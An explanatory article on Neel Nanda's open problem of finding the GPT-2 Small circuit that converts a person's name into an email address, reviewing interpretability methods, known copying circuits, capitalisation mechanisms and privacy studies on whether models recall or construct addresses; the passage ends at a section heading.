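# Finding the circuit that turns a person's name into an email address

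## What is the problem, and has anyone solved it?

Given the text "Katy Johnson <", the language model GPT-2 Small often continues with "katy_johnson", the start of an email address. GPT-2 Small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it only predicts how a text continues. It learned a procedure for turning names into addresses during training, without anyone programming it in, and that procedure is stored somewhere in its roughly hundred million numerical parameters. Finding it is an open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internals.

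The problem comes from Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022–23), a series of posts aimed mainly at people new to the field. Nanda is an interpretability researcher, now at Google DeepMind.

### The parts of the model and the tools for studying them

GPT-2 Small reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a single symbol, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and twelve layers read from it and add to it in turn. From the finished vector at the last position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. An address like "katy_johnson" is longer than one token,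 so the model has to run several times, each time with its previous output added to the text.

Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, a head at "<" can attend to the position that holds "Katy" and write something about that token into the residual stream at "<". The MLP then transforms what is already there, working on each position separately. A circuit is the subset of these components, together with their connections, that carries out one particular behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, similarly describe circuit analysis as the search for "sparse subgraphs" of a model, meaning that most of the model should not matter for the task.

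To find which components matter, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the email task, the right token might be the first token of "katy" and the wrong one the first token of "mary". A logit difference of *d* makes the right token e^*d* times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 3 makes it about twenty times as probable. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as context suggesting that an email address comes next.

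Researchers also need a way to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "Katy Johnson <" and "Mary Johnson <", and replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the logit difference drops, that component was carrying information about the first name. Ablation, a cruder method, removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with an average over many prompts. The more the prediction worsens, the more the model was relying on that component. A head that only detects that an email address comes next could look important under ablation but have no effect in this patching test, because both prompts lead to an address.

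### The entry in Nanda's list

Problem 2.5 is a single line in which Nanda names the task, "Converting names to emails", gives the Katy Johnson example, and remarks that GPT-2 Small is "pretty good at this!" Nanda includes no accuracy figure or second name, and doesn't say how often the model predicts an underscore rather than a dot or no separator.

Nanda rates the problem B*. The introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains the scale, which runs from A, a good beginner's problem that might take a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious idea that still needs a lot of scoping. A B problem is approachable for beginners but substantial, "likely at least several weeks to do", though some partial progress should be much easier. The asterisk marks problems he found exciting, an entirely subjective judgment. He warns that the difficulty ratings are also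 rough guesses, especially the time estimates.

Under the same entry, Nanda adds a harder version, rated C and without an asterisk. A C problem is "harder or fuzzier" and could fill an internship of two or three months. The prompt gives the name Jess Smith and describes the address as "last name dot first name k @ gmail", so the model does not have to guess its form. Nanda does not print the answer, but the natural reading is that the local part (the part before the @ sign) is "smith.jessk". To produce this, the model would have to match "last name" to Smith, put it before the first name, turn "dot" into a full stop and add the "k". The community trackers of the list number this version 2.6, but Nanda's post uses that number for a problem about factual recall.

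### Why he wanted circuits like this one

When he wrote the list, Nanda counted "maybe three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models", and he wanted at least 20. His long-term aim was to reverse-engineer frontier models, and he saw small, real models as the next step up from toy models that researchers had trained in order to study them.

His example was the indirect object identification circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. He conceded that a sceptic could call this a cherry-picked task on a tiny model, but answered that the work had taught him things that looked general. When the researchers disabled the heads that did the main job, other heads took over, so the model had built-in redundancy. It had also reused existing components instead of forming new ones. A circuit that people already understand is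 also useful for checking other methods, since researchers can see what a less resource-intensive or more scalable technique finds and misses there. Each new circuit would add a test case and some evidence on whether the same principles recur.

He advised choosing an "algorithmic-ish" task with a single-token answer, two natural candidates to compare (one right, one wrong), and a pattern that is common in the training data. He also recommended starting with the smallest model that can do the task.

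The email task meets only some of these standards. It is algorithmic, since a programmer could write the rule in a line or two. It is probably also common in training data, because a name followed by an address in angle brackets is the standard format of an email header. But the answer is several tokens long, and it has no obvious wrong answer to compare it with, like the other person's name in a sentence about two people, so a researcher has to invent one.

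Nanda expected tasks that rely on MLP layers to be harder, because researchers understand those layers much less well than attention heads. One reason, according to Dunefsky and colleagues, is that a human-interpretable feature is typically spread over extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Attention heads copy the name forward, but the change from "Katy" to "katy" might happen either in an MLP layer or in a head as it copies. How well the email task suits a beginner depends largely on which of these is true.

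### The record of attempts

Two public trackers cover the list. Jay Bailey made the first, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which has one column for finished work and another for people who have started on a problem. As of 26 September 2025, both columns were empty for 2.5 and for the harder 2.6. Neighbouring rows link to a post and a paper on how GPT-2 Small continues sequences such as days of the week, a paper on factual recall, and a preliminary circuit for choosing gendered pronouns. In another row, one person had signed up in 2024 to study capital letters after full stops.

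The second tracker is a more readable copy in Coda, an online document tool. On 28 March 2026, its main table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed no existing work on either version of the problem. Its page for this category, *Circuits in the wild*, still showed none on 19 April 2026, though it did show existing work on factual recall and on a replication of the indirect object circuit.

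An empty row is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved, though, because the spreadsheet gets an entry only when somebody leaves a comment and the maintainer approves it. Researchers have published a circuit for problem 2.4, which asks how GPT-2 Small forms three-letter acronyms, but neither tracker links to it.

A general web search found no published circuit for the email task either. One may still exist, because many people took problems from Nanda's list for practice, and practice work tends to end up in a hackathon entry, a course report or a code repository that nobody advertises. It was also easy to start. TransformerLens, a software library for studying models of this type, comes with a demonstration notebook that applies the standard techniques to a real circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Nanda told newcomers to copy it and put in their own prompts. It would be a little surprising if nobody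 had tried that on the email task.

The nearest thing on public record is a single entry on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal features of language models. The entry covers one of 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 8. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to break the residual stream vector into many components, only a few of which are active at once.) An automatic labeller, GPT-4o mini, described this direction as "email addresses, particularly those associated with certain names and domains". So GPT-2 Small may well represent something about addresses partway through its layers. But a machine-written label for one feature doesn't explain how the feature becomes active or whether the model uses it to write "katy".

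### Whether such circuits are still worth finding

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calling the list "fairly out of date". He no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, noting for example that it does not discuss sparse autoencoders. By early 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, written for applicants to a research training programme, he was asking whether anyone needs circuit analysis if sparse autoencoders can find the right concepts. He also listed "Are circuits real?" among the questions he had no idea how to research.

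By September 2025 he considered this kind of circuit analysis one of the field's past fads. He complained that once researchers had found the small set of components behind a task, there was rarely an obvious next step, that the heads and layers involved often had no single clear meaning, and that the real mechanism was usually messier than the published one. He thought enough such papers existed that identifying another circuit was a contribution only if it revealed something deeper and less obvious about the model. He still thought activation patching was worth learning, and told beginners not to worry about novelty in their first throwaway projects. On that view, problem 2.5 remains a reasonable exercise, but a list of the heads involved would not make much of a paper.

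Nanda's team followed in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from completely reverse-engineering networks to problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI. One obstacle they cite is self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher disables one, making the results of experiments like ablation harder to interpret. Nanda had earlier listed this redundancy among the rewards of circuit work. He and his colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and do not say that it is useless or should stop. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms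 towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that claims of the programme's failure are exaggerated, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further and argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are legible building blocks that researchers can study directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, the MLP part of a task like 2.5 should be easier than Nanda assumed.

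Of Nanda's original reasons, the one that has held up best is that known circuits make good test cases. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained GPT-2 Small cross-layer transcoders, a newer tool that describes a model's computation as interactions between learned features. They checked whether the transcoders recovered the mechanism behind the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to pick an end year later than a given start year. They chose that task because its circuit was already well characterised. An email circuit could serve the same purpose, and unlike greater-than, the email task requires the model to assemble its answer over several tokens.

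## What must the model do, and does it build the address or recall it?

GPT-2 Small writes "katy_johnson" one token at a time, and each step needs different information. The table shows the steps for an illustrative split into tokens, but GPT-2's tokenizer may divide these names differently.

| Written so far | Next token | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | k | Recognise that an address is due, find the first name, start it in lower case |
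| k | aty | Finish the first name |
| katy | _ | Detect that the first name is complete, choose a separator |
| katy_ | john | Find the surname, start it in lower case |
| katy_john | son | Finish the surname |
| katy_johnson | @ | Stop |

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. A "<" can also open an HTML tag or mean "less than", and only the full name in front of it makes an address likely. The model then has to pick "Katy" over "Johnson" and produce a token that begins the lower-case spelling. Later steps are easier because the model can also use its own output. Once it has written "katy_", for example, the underscore is a strong sign that a surname comes next.

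Nanda warns in the toy models part of his list that once a model has seen the first token of a long answer, the rest is much easier to produce and may depend on other, much simpler circuits. The "email circuit" may therefore be several circuits, and an experiment that averaged over all six steps would blend them.

The prompt supplies everything the model needs for the local part (before the @ sign) except the choice of format. It doesn't supply the domain after the @ sign, so the model can only recall or guess it.

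### How capitals and spaces change the tokens

People can easily put a word in lower case because they see its letters, but GPT-2 Small receives only token numbers, which don't show how a word is spelled. In an example from the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's tokenizer turns "The" into token 464 and " the", with a small t and a leading space, into token 262. The model has to learn from its training text that these are the same word. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lesson by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, traces much of the odd behaviour of language models to tokenization.

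Spaces matter because the tokenizer usually includes the space before a word in that word's token. In Nanda's example, " Claire" with a space in front is one token, but "Claire" without the space is two, "Cl" and "aire". He suggested testing whether a two-layer toy model misses the repetition when a name appears once in each form, and whether a third layer fixes the problem.

In the email task, the surname loses both its leading space and its capital, going from " Johnson" in the prompt to "johnson" after the underscore. The first name has a leading space in "From: Katy Johnson <" but not when "Katy" opens the text. A small edit to the prompt can therefore change which tokens the model has to match and how many there are.

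GPT-2's tokenizer never joins letters to punctuation, so an underscore or dot between two names is always its own token. Without a separator, one token can contain letters from both names. The tokenizer might divide "kjohnson" into "k", "john" and "son", or into "kj", "ohn" and "son" (both splits are illustrative). In the second case, the model couldn't write the initial and then copy the surname, because "kj" contains both the initial and the surname's first letter.

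### Ten reasonable addresses for one name

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) sorts name-based addresses into 28 patterns: one for single-word names, ten for two-word names and 17 for three-word names. For Katy Johnson, the ten two-word patterns give katy.johnson, katy_johnson, katyjohnson, katy, johnson, kjohnson, katyj, jkaty, johnsonk and kj. More than half of the addresses in the paper's collection followed a recognisable pattern.

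Nanda's answer is only one of these. Huang and colleagues used the first initial and surname, as in "kjohnson", when they had to guess an address from a two-word name with no other clues.

This complicates any measurement of the task. Seven of the ten addresses begin with "k", so if the model's first token is "k", a researcher can't tell whether it will write "katy_johnson", "kjohnson" or just "kj". Even after "katy", the next character could be a dot, an underscore, the start of the surname, the surname's initial alone or the @ sign. The model's choice there probably depends more on which formats were common in its training data than on how well it handles names.

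### Tests on real people's addresses

Huang and colleagues studied privacy, to find out whether an attacker could extract someone's email address by giving a language model the person's name. They tested the 125-million, 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest is about the size of GPT-2 Small. The training data for all three included the Enron emails, a public archive of more than 600,000 messages from the collapsed energy company.

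The researchers took 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from this archive. They counted an answer as correct only if the first address in the model's output matched the real one exactly. Addresses at Enron itself, which would have been the interesting cases for Nanda's problem, follow an obvious pattern of first name, dot and surname. The researchers left them out because they thought models could reproduce this pattern too easily for the test to be meaningful.

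| What the prompt contained | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then an opening bracket and "mailto:" | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| The same, after the header of a forwarded email | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.24% | not tested |
| Name and domain, no examples | 0.99% | 16.55% | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| Name and five examples from the same domain | 21.28% | 35.05% | 37.06% | 46.85% |
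| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 1.11% | 5.53% | 8.80% | not tested |

The prompt in the first row is the closest to Nanda's. No model got any address right with it, though the models nearly always wrote an address. A model that turns every name into a sensible local part would still fail this test if it guessed the wrong domain.

Scores rose sharply once the prompt contained the domain and a few examples that showed the organisation's format. The simple rule applied the most common format among the examples to the new name. It beat every model but still missed more than half of the addresses, because many people's addresses don't follow from their names and their colleagues' formats. A system that only builds addresses therefore can't come close to 100% on this test. The 125M model got 689 addresses right, compared with 1,517 for the rule, and all but six of the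 model's correct answers followed a standard pattern.

Exact matching also misses partial success. With the domain in the prompt but no examples, the 125M model wrote an address for only 989 of the names. The local part was right in 154 cases, but the whole address was right in only 32, even though the model could have copied the domain from the prompt. Nanda's task requires only the local part.

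A more basic limitation is that these tests count an answer as correct only if it matches the person's real address. If the real Katy Johnson used "kjohnson", then "katy_johnson" would count as wrong, even though it is plausible. The results show that a model about the size of GPT-2 Small can often build an address when it has examples to follow, but they can't show how often GPT-2 Small does so on Nanda's prompt, which none of these studies tried.

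### The case for building by rule

When a model produces someone's real address, it may have recalled the address or made a good guess. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by measuring how much of each address was already in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on names and addresses in 32 languages.

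Their measure removes capitals and punctuation from the prompt and the address, finds the longest string of characters the two share, and divides that string's length by the length of the address. They do this separately for the local part and the domain (without its ending, such as ".com"), then average the two scores, weighted by length.

If the prompt is "name: Katy Johnson, email:" and a Gmail address has the local part "katy_johnson", all 11 letters of "katyjohnson" appear in the prompt, so the local part scores 1. "Gmail" shares four of its five letters with "email", so the domain scores 0.8. The overall overlap is (11 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 16, or about 0.94. With the local part "sunflower82", the overlap would be about 0.31.

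The models recovered the correct address from a name in at most 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and their local parts were nearly identical to the owners' names, with average overlaps between 0.91 and 0.99. The highest figure came from the 560-million-parameter model, which has a GPT-2-type architecture. The 13B model recovered none of the addresses with below-average overlap, in any language.

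We would expect this from a model that joins the parts of the name and adds the most popular domain. A model that recalls addresses should also produce some that look nothing like their owners' names, at least occasionally. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Luo and colleagues replaced the translated prompts with English ones, the 13B model's recoveries rose from 172 to 307, mostly because it recovered more Gmail addresses. They suspect that the letters "mail" in the English prompt steered the model toward Gmail.

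High overlap alone can't rule out memory, since a model may have memorised an address that contains its owner's name. The more convincing test used 16,826 examples whose addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models recovered unseen addresses almost as often as seen ones, so memory of the particular address seems to have contributed very little.

The measure counts only one unbroken string, so "johnson.katy" scores just 7/11, or 0.64, even though a simple rule produces it. A low overlap is therefore not enough to show that a model recalled an address.

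### The case for recall

Some of the GPT-Neo results are hard to explain by any rule about names. When Huang and colleagues gave the 2.7B model the 200 tokens that came before each address in the training data, it recovered 285 addresses, and 42 of them fitted none of the 28 patterns. Some of those 42 may have appeared in the 200 tokens. Luo and colleagues found in their own tests with preceding text that recovered addresses overlapped heavily with the prompt. But that probably doesn't explain all 42.

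The addresses that the 2.7B model recovered this way also appeared more often in the data, a median of 30 times against 6 for the whole test set. When the model had the domain and five examples instead, the median for recovered addresses was 7. Repetition helps memorisation, so the difference suggests that the model mostly recalled addresses in the first test and mostly built them in the second.

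Recall was much rarer in the 125M model, the closest in size to GPT-2 Small. With the same 200 tokens, it recovered 36 addresses, and only one of them did not fit a pattern.

Huang and colleagues also compared seen and unseen addresses, and their result suggests that the model relies on memory. With the email header in the prompt, the 2.7B model's score fell from 1.24% to 0.19% on addresses absent from its training data. This does not necessarily conflict with the later result from Luo and colleagues, who compared seen and unseen addresses at equal overlap, because Huang and colleagues compared only the totals. If their unseen set had rarer domains or fewer name-based addresses, memory would not account for all of the fall. The longer header may also have prompted recall that a bare name does not.

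Larger models recover more addresses. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Shao, Huang and colleagues tested models on 3,294 Enron pairs. A 20-billion-parameter model got 109 addresses right (3.31%) with the email header, and 40 of these matched the training text word for word. The researchers treated the other 69 as evidence that the model had linked the name to the address, but some of those could be good guesses. They note that addresses are easier to guess than phone numbers because they often contain the owner's name. The best score on phone numbers was 0.81%.

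The clearest evidence of recall in the GPT-2 family comes from its largest model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained it on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each exactly once. They then prompted it with thousands of ten-token snippets of unrelated web text. The model produced some of the inserted addresses, although the researchers had not supplied the owners' names.

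Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model had trained on other text containing similar names. When they removed the text with matching names and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of the 177 could still be extracted. Part of this drop may be chance, because in a separate check on four addresses, retraining on fresh data made them extractable in only about 36% of trials. But the rate here was under 6%, so the matching names very probably mattered. A model's memory of one person's address apparently depends partly on what it has learned from other people's names.

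GPT-2 Small could combine recall and construction too. In a separate entry on memorisation, Nanda mentions that GPT-2 can sometimes recall people's contact information. For "Katy Johnson", the model might copy the name from the prompt, or "katy_johnson" might have appeared often enough in the training data for the model to complete it from memory. Using an invented name would rule out recall of the whole address, but the model would still need to have learned which lower-case tokens correspond to the pieces of that name.

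## Which known copying mechanisms could do the work?

To write an address for an invented name, GPT-2 Small has to find the first name in the prompt, move it to the position where the address begins, and change it from " Katy" to "katy". Researchers have worked out several circuits that find and move words, including some in GPT-2 Small. They know much less about how a model changes a word's form.

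### Induction heads

The best-understood copying component is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as the second half of a two-head circuit. Suppose a text contains " Katy Johnson" and, some lines later, " Katy" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at " Johnson" now encodes that " Katy" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second " Katy" uses this information to attend to " Johnson" and raises its logit as the next token. This works even on random sequences of tokens, so it does not depend on having memorised which tokens go together.

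Plain induction can't start the address after "Katy Johnson <" because the current token, "<", doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. If a longer email header listed Mary Smith and her address first, induction would have an earlier "<" to match, but it would predict "mary", the start of the wrong address.

Induction looks more promising for the surname. Once the model has written "katy_", a case-insensitive match could lead back to " Katy" and then to " Johnson". This is only a hypothesis, and it would require another head to first carry "katy" forward one position, because the current token is "_", which matches nothing. If the model wrote the name as "k" and "aty", the match would also have to connect "aty" with " Katy".

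Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in larger models can match tokens that are similar but not identical. They give examples, including translation, but say they can't yet prove the mechanism in general.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on case, from four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning as a unit. In one test, the prompt listed ten words and the model had to repeat them in capitals or with a capital first letter. The researchers then ablated one kind of head at a time. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense without its token heads, and it translated worse without its concept heads, but it could still change case after ablating either kind alone.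 Llama-3-8b seemed to use a blend of both kinds to change case.

Large models can evidently copy a word and change its case in more than one way. But these models are more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 Small, and the test involved adding capitals, whereas the email task requires removing them.

### Name mover heads

Name mover heads copy a name without needing an earlier match. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them in GPT-2 Small while studying indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

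The circuit has 26 heads in 7 groups. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared twice, and previous-token heads and induction heads also help to detect this repetition. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from him. The name mover heads, working at the end of the sentence, then attend to Mary and copy her name. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers provide the redundancy that interested Nanda. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

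The main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.) To check that they copy names in general, the researchers used each head's OV circuit, the weights that determine what a head writes when it attends to a given token. They calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a particular name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

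In the email task, a name mover at "<" could attend to " Katy" and copy it. That would favour " Katy", with its space and capital, over "katy". Copying also doesn't explain why the head would attend to " Katy" rather than " Johnson". Neither name is repeated, so duplicate detection can't distinguish them.

The copying test checks only whether the original token scores highly, so it doesn't rule out a simpler solution. If " Katy" and "katy" have similar vectors, a head that raises the score of one may also slightly raise the score of the other. The model would then only need to raise the scores of lower-case tokens without a leading space in general, and wouldn't have to convert each name separately.

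### The acronym circuit

The closest solved task is predicting three-letter acronyms, problem 2.4 on Nanda's list. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) examines how GPT-2 Small continues text such as "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". As in the email task, the model must build a multi-token answer from the words just before an opening bracket.

They made 800 prompts from unlikely combinations of nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", so that the model couldn't have memorised the acronyms. For each letter, they measured the logit difference between the right capital and the highest-scoring wrong one. The average was 2.22. A difference of that size makes the right letter about nine times as probable as the wrong one.

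They then used activation patching with three kinds of altered prompt. The table shows each kind for the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the correct third letter of the acronym is "L".

| What they changed | Altered prompt | Result of patching |
|---|---|---|
| The current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | A large effect, mostly through four heads |
| The previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | A smaller effect, spread over many heads |
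| The letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | A larger effect than changing the previous words |

The four heads, called letter mover heads, are 8.11, 10.10, 9.9 and 11.4. They attend from the end of the prompt to the capital letter that should come next, and copy it. The letters already written help them find the right capital. A weaker route carries similar information from the previous words, through three approximate previous-token heads (1.0, 2.2 and 4.11) and head 5.8. Head 9.9 is also one of the name movers, so it is a natural first head to check in the email task.

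These eight heads make up the whole circuit. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the other 136 heads with averages, the model did the task slightly better.

The patching tests showed no important role for MLP layers. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected this because the task mostly requires moving information between positions. But their altered prompts all led to acronyms too, so the tests could have missed an MLP layer that promoted capital letters equally on every prompt. Similar tests on email addresses could just as easily miss an MLP layer that always promoted lower case.

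The researchers also asked how the heads find the first word before the model has written any letters. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding to each token, a vector that encodes its place in the text. Swapping these vectors between the first and third capitals made almost no difference. Position also affects how strongly heads attend to the first token of the text. This attention tends to weaken further into the text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the researchers swapped both the vectors and this attention, head 8.11 mostly attended to the third capital when it should have attended to the first.

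The same clue could help the model distinguish " Katy" from " Johnson". But swaps between neighbouring words had little effect in the acronym task, and a first name and surname may be only one token apart. A previous-token head that marks " Johnson" as the word after " Katy" might give a clearer signal.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate what the letter movers' OV circuits write when these heads attend to each capital letter. They found that attending to " C", with a leading space, raises the logit of "C" without one. This is the most useful finding for the email task because it is a precedent for changing a token's form while copying it, with no MLP layer involved. The precedent is only partial, because the heads probably also raise the logit of " C", and the letter stays a capital.

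The choice of words is a more serious limit. The researchers kept only the 381 nouns, out of 6,775, that GPT-2's tokenizer splits after the capital letter, as in " C" and "ane", so the circuit never had to extract a letter from a token that holds a whole word. The email circuit would have to do this if " Katy" were one token and the address began with "k".

### Where the capital could disappear

The model could lowercase the name in a head's OV circuit while copying it, or in an MLP layer before or after the copying. Either component might do this by shifting the residual stream along a "begins with a capital letter" direction by the same amount for every name. When proposing a different problem, about capital letters after full stops, Nanda predicted that researchers would find such a direction.

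For OV circuits, the best evidence beyond the acronym heads comes from *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025). The researchers added together the OV matrices of 80 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the result to the model's internal vectors for words, which brought out how each word was written. In the transformed vectors, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave roughly "dancing", and sums like this worked more often than with the original vectors. Copying heads therefore carry information about a word's written form in a way that allows some changes of form by simple addition and subtraction. But the researchers did this arithmetic themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a head ever changes a word's case.

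The evidence for MLP layers is stronger. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from the same family as GPT-2 Small. In one task, the prompt contained questions about the colours of objects, with "Silver" as the first answer. The model then had to answer "Brown", capitalising a word that appeared in the text only as "brown".

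The researchers converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The lower-case word rose to the top first, and the capitalised version replaced it later. They traced the switch to the output of a late MLP layer and saved that output as a fixed vector. They then gave the model repeating strings of unrelated words, with nothing to suggest a change of case, and replaced the output of the last six MLP layers with the saved vector. The capitalised form of the target word became the top prediction 53.5% of the time, so one vector could capitalise many different words.

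Merullo and colleagues also report that subtracting this vector makes a word's first letter lower case, which is the change the email task needs. Their results support this less directly. Subtraction cut accuracy to zero when the correct answer began with a capital, and reduced accuracy less than addition did when the correct answer was in lower case. Neither result measures how often a capitalised word in the prompt came out in lower case.

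Attention heads may first copy the word to the end of the prompt, and later layers may then transform it. In the email task, a name mover would copy " Katy" and an MLP layer would turn it into "katy". GPT-2 Small has few layers left for the second step, because its main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and its last layer is 11. Merullo and colleagues saw this order in most of the models they tested, but less distinctly in the smaller ones.

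They also found that removing late MLP layers did much more damage when the model had to change a word's form than when the right form was already in the prompt. The email task should therefore depend on MLP layers, because "katy" isn't in the prompt. But the acronym task also requires a token that isn't in the prompt, "C" instead of " C", and tests on that task showed no important role for MLP layers. Attention heads may be able to remove a leading space but not change a capital to lowercase, or the acronym tests may have missed a constant contribution from the MLP layers.

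A capitalisation direction fits these results, and the idea predates them. *Word Equations* (2020) represents capitalisation by the average vector of all capitalised words, using word embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector. The vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 Medium seems to work similarly. This explanation is compatible with one based on an MLP layer, since the layer could produce the shift along that direction.

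The model would also need a signal for when to apply the shift. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a small set of heads that seem to carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. The tasks include capitalising a word and giving its first letter in lower case. In their work on induction, Feucht and colleagues transferred the output of such heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model then gave the same word in English instead of Russian.

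A model can therefore handle the choice of a word separately from its form. In the email task, the name followed by "<" might set the form while a name mover supplies the name. This analogy is looser than the others because the function vector experiments used prompts with several worked examples, and Nanda's prompt has none.

### When the name comes out in pieces

Changing case is simplest when both versions of a name are single tokens, but often they aren't. In cl100k, a later OpenAI tokenizer, 5,178 words are a single token in one form but several tokens in another, according to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026).

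Merullo and colleagues found that their capitalising vector worked less well on words whose capitalised form splits into several tokens. "Purple", for instance, splits into "Pur" and "ple". Because "Pur" also begins many other words, it has no simple relation to "purple". Turning " Katy" into "k" and then "aty" would raise the same difficulty.

Addresses that use an initial, such as "kjohnson", may be even harder to produce with this mechanism. Many names start with "k", and Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the vector mechanism in relations where several inputs lead to one output. "kjohnson" and "katy_johnson" might therefore depend on different circuits.

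To write a name in pieces, the model needs to know something about how its tokens are spelled. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) reports that a second network could learn to spell tokens from their embeddings (the vectors a model starts with), including tokens that the second network had not seen in training. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, could also predict from an embedding whether a token contained a particular letter. They argue that models learn which letters tokens contain partly because the tokenizer splits related words in different ways.

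The first letter seems to be the easiest to recover. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models with about 7 billion parameters. In three of them, a classifier identified a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time. It did worse on later letters, which became reliably readable only in the models' middle and upper layers.

The classifier had to be non-linear, because a linear one couldn't extract the letters from the embeddings. An OV circuit is linear, so if GPT-2 Small's embeddings are similar, a head couldn't get "k" directly from the embedding of " Katy". An MLP layer would have to make the letter available first, and an early one could do this at the position of " Katy", before any head copies the name. However, Hiraoka and Inui studied much larger models, and excluded even models with 3 billion parameters because they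 couldn't spell well enough.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) followed an 18-layer model as it extracted letters from whole-word tokens. The model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Attention heads carried information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it promoted that word's first letter, and MLP layers amplified the result. MLP layers had no such visible role in the GPT-2 Small circuit, where each capital was already a separate token.

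The method takes the heads' attention as given, so it doesn't explain how the model found the right words. We also learn little from it about changing case, because the model's tokenizer marks capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token. The model actually wrote "dag" in lowercase. GPT-2 Small has no such marker.

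## How could the circuit be found and checked?

A study of the email task could reuse methods that have worked on other circuits in GPT-2 Small. Nobody has published such a study, so the design here is a proposal and the results are predictions. The researcher would first measure how often the model does the task, since Nanda gives no figure. If the model rarely ranks "katy" above other names after "<", there is no circuit to look for.

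### Choosing the names

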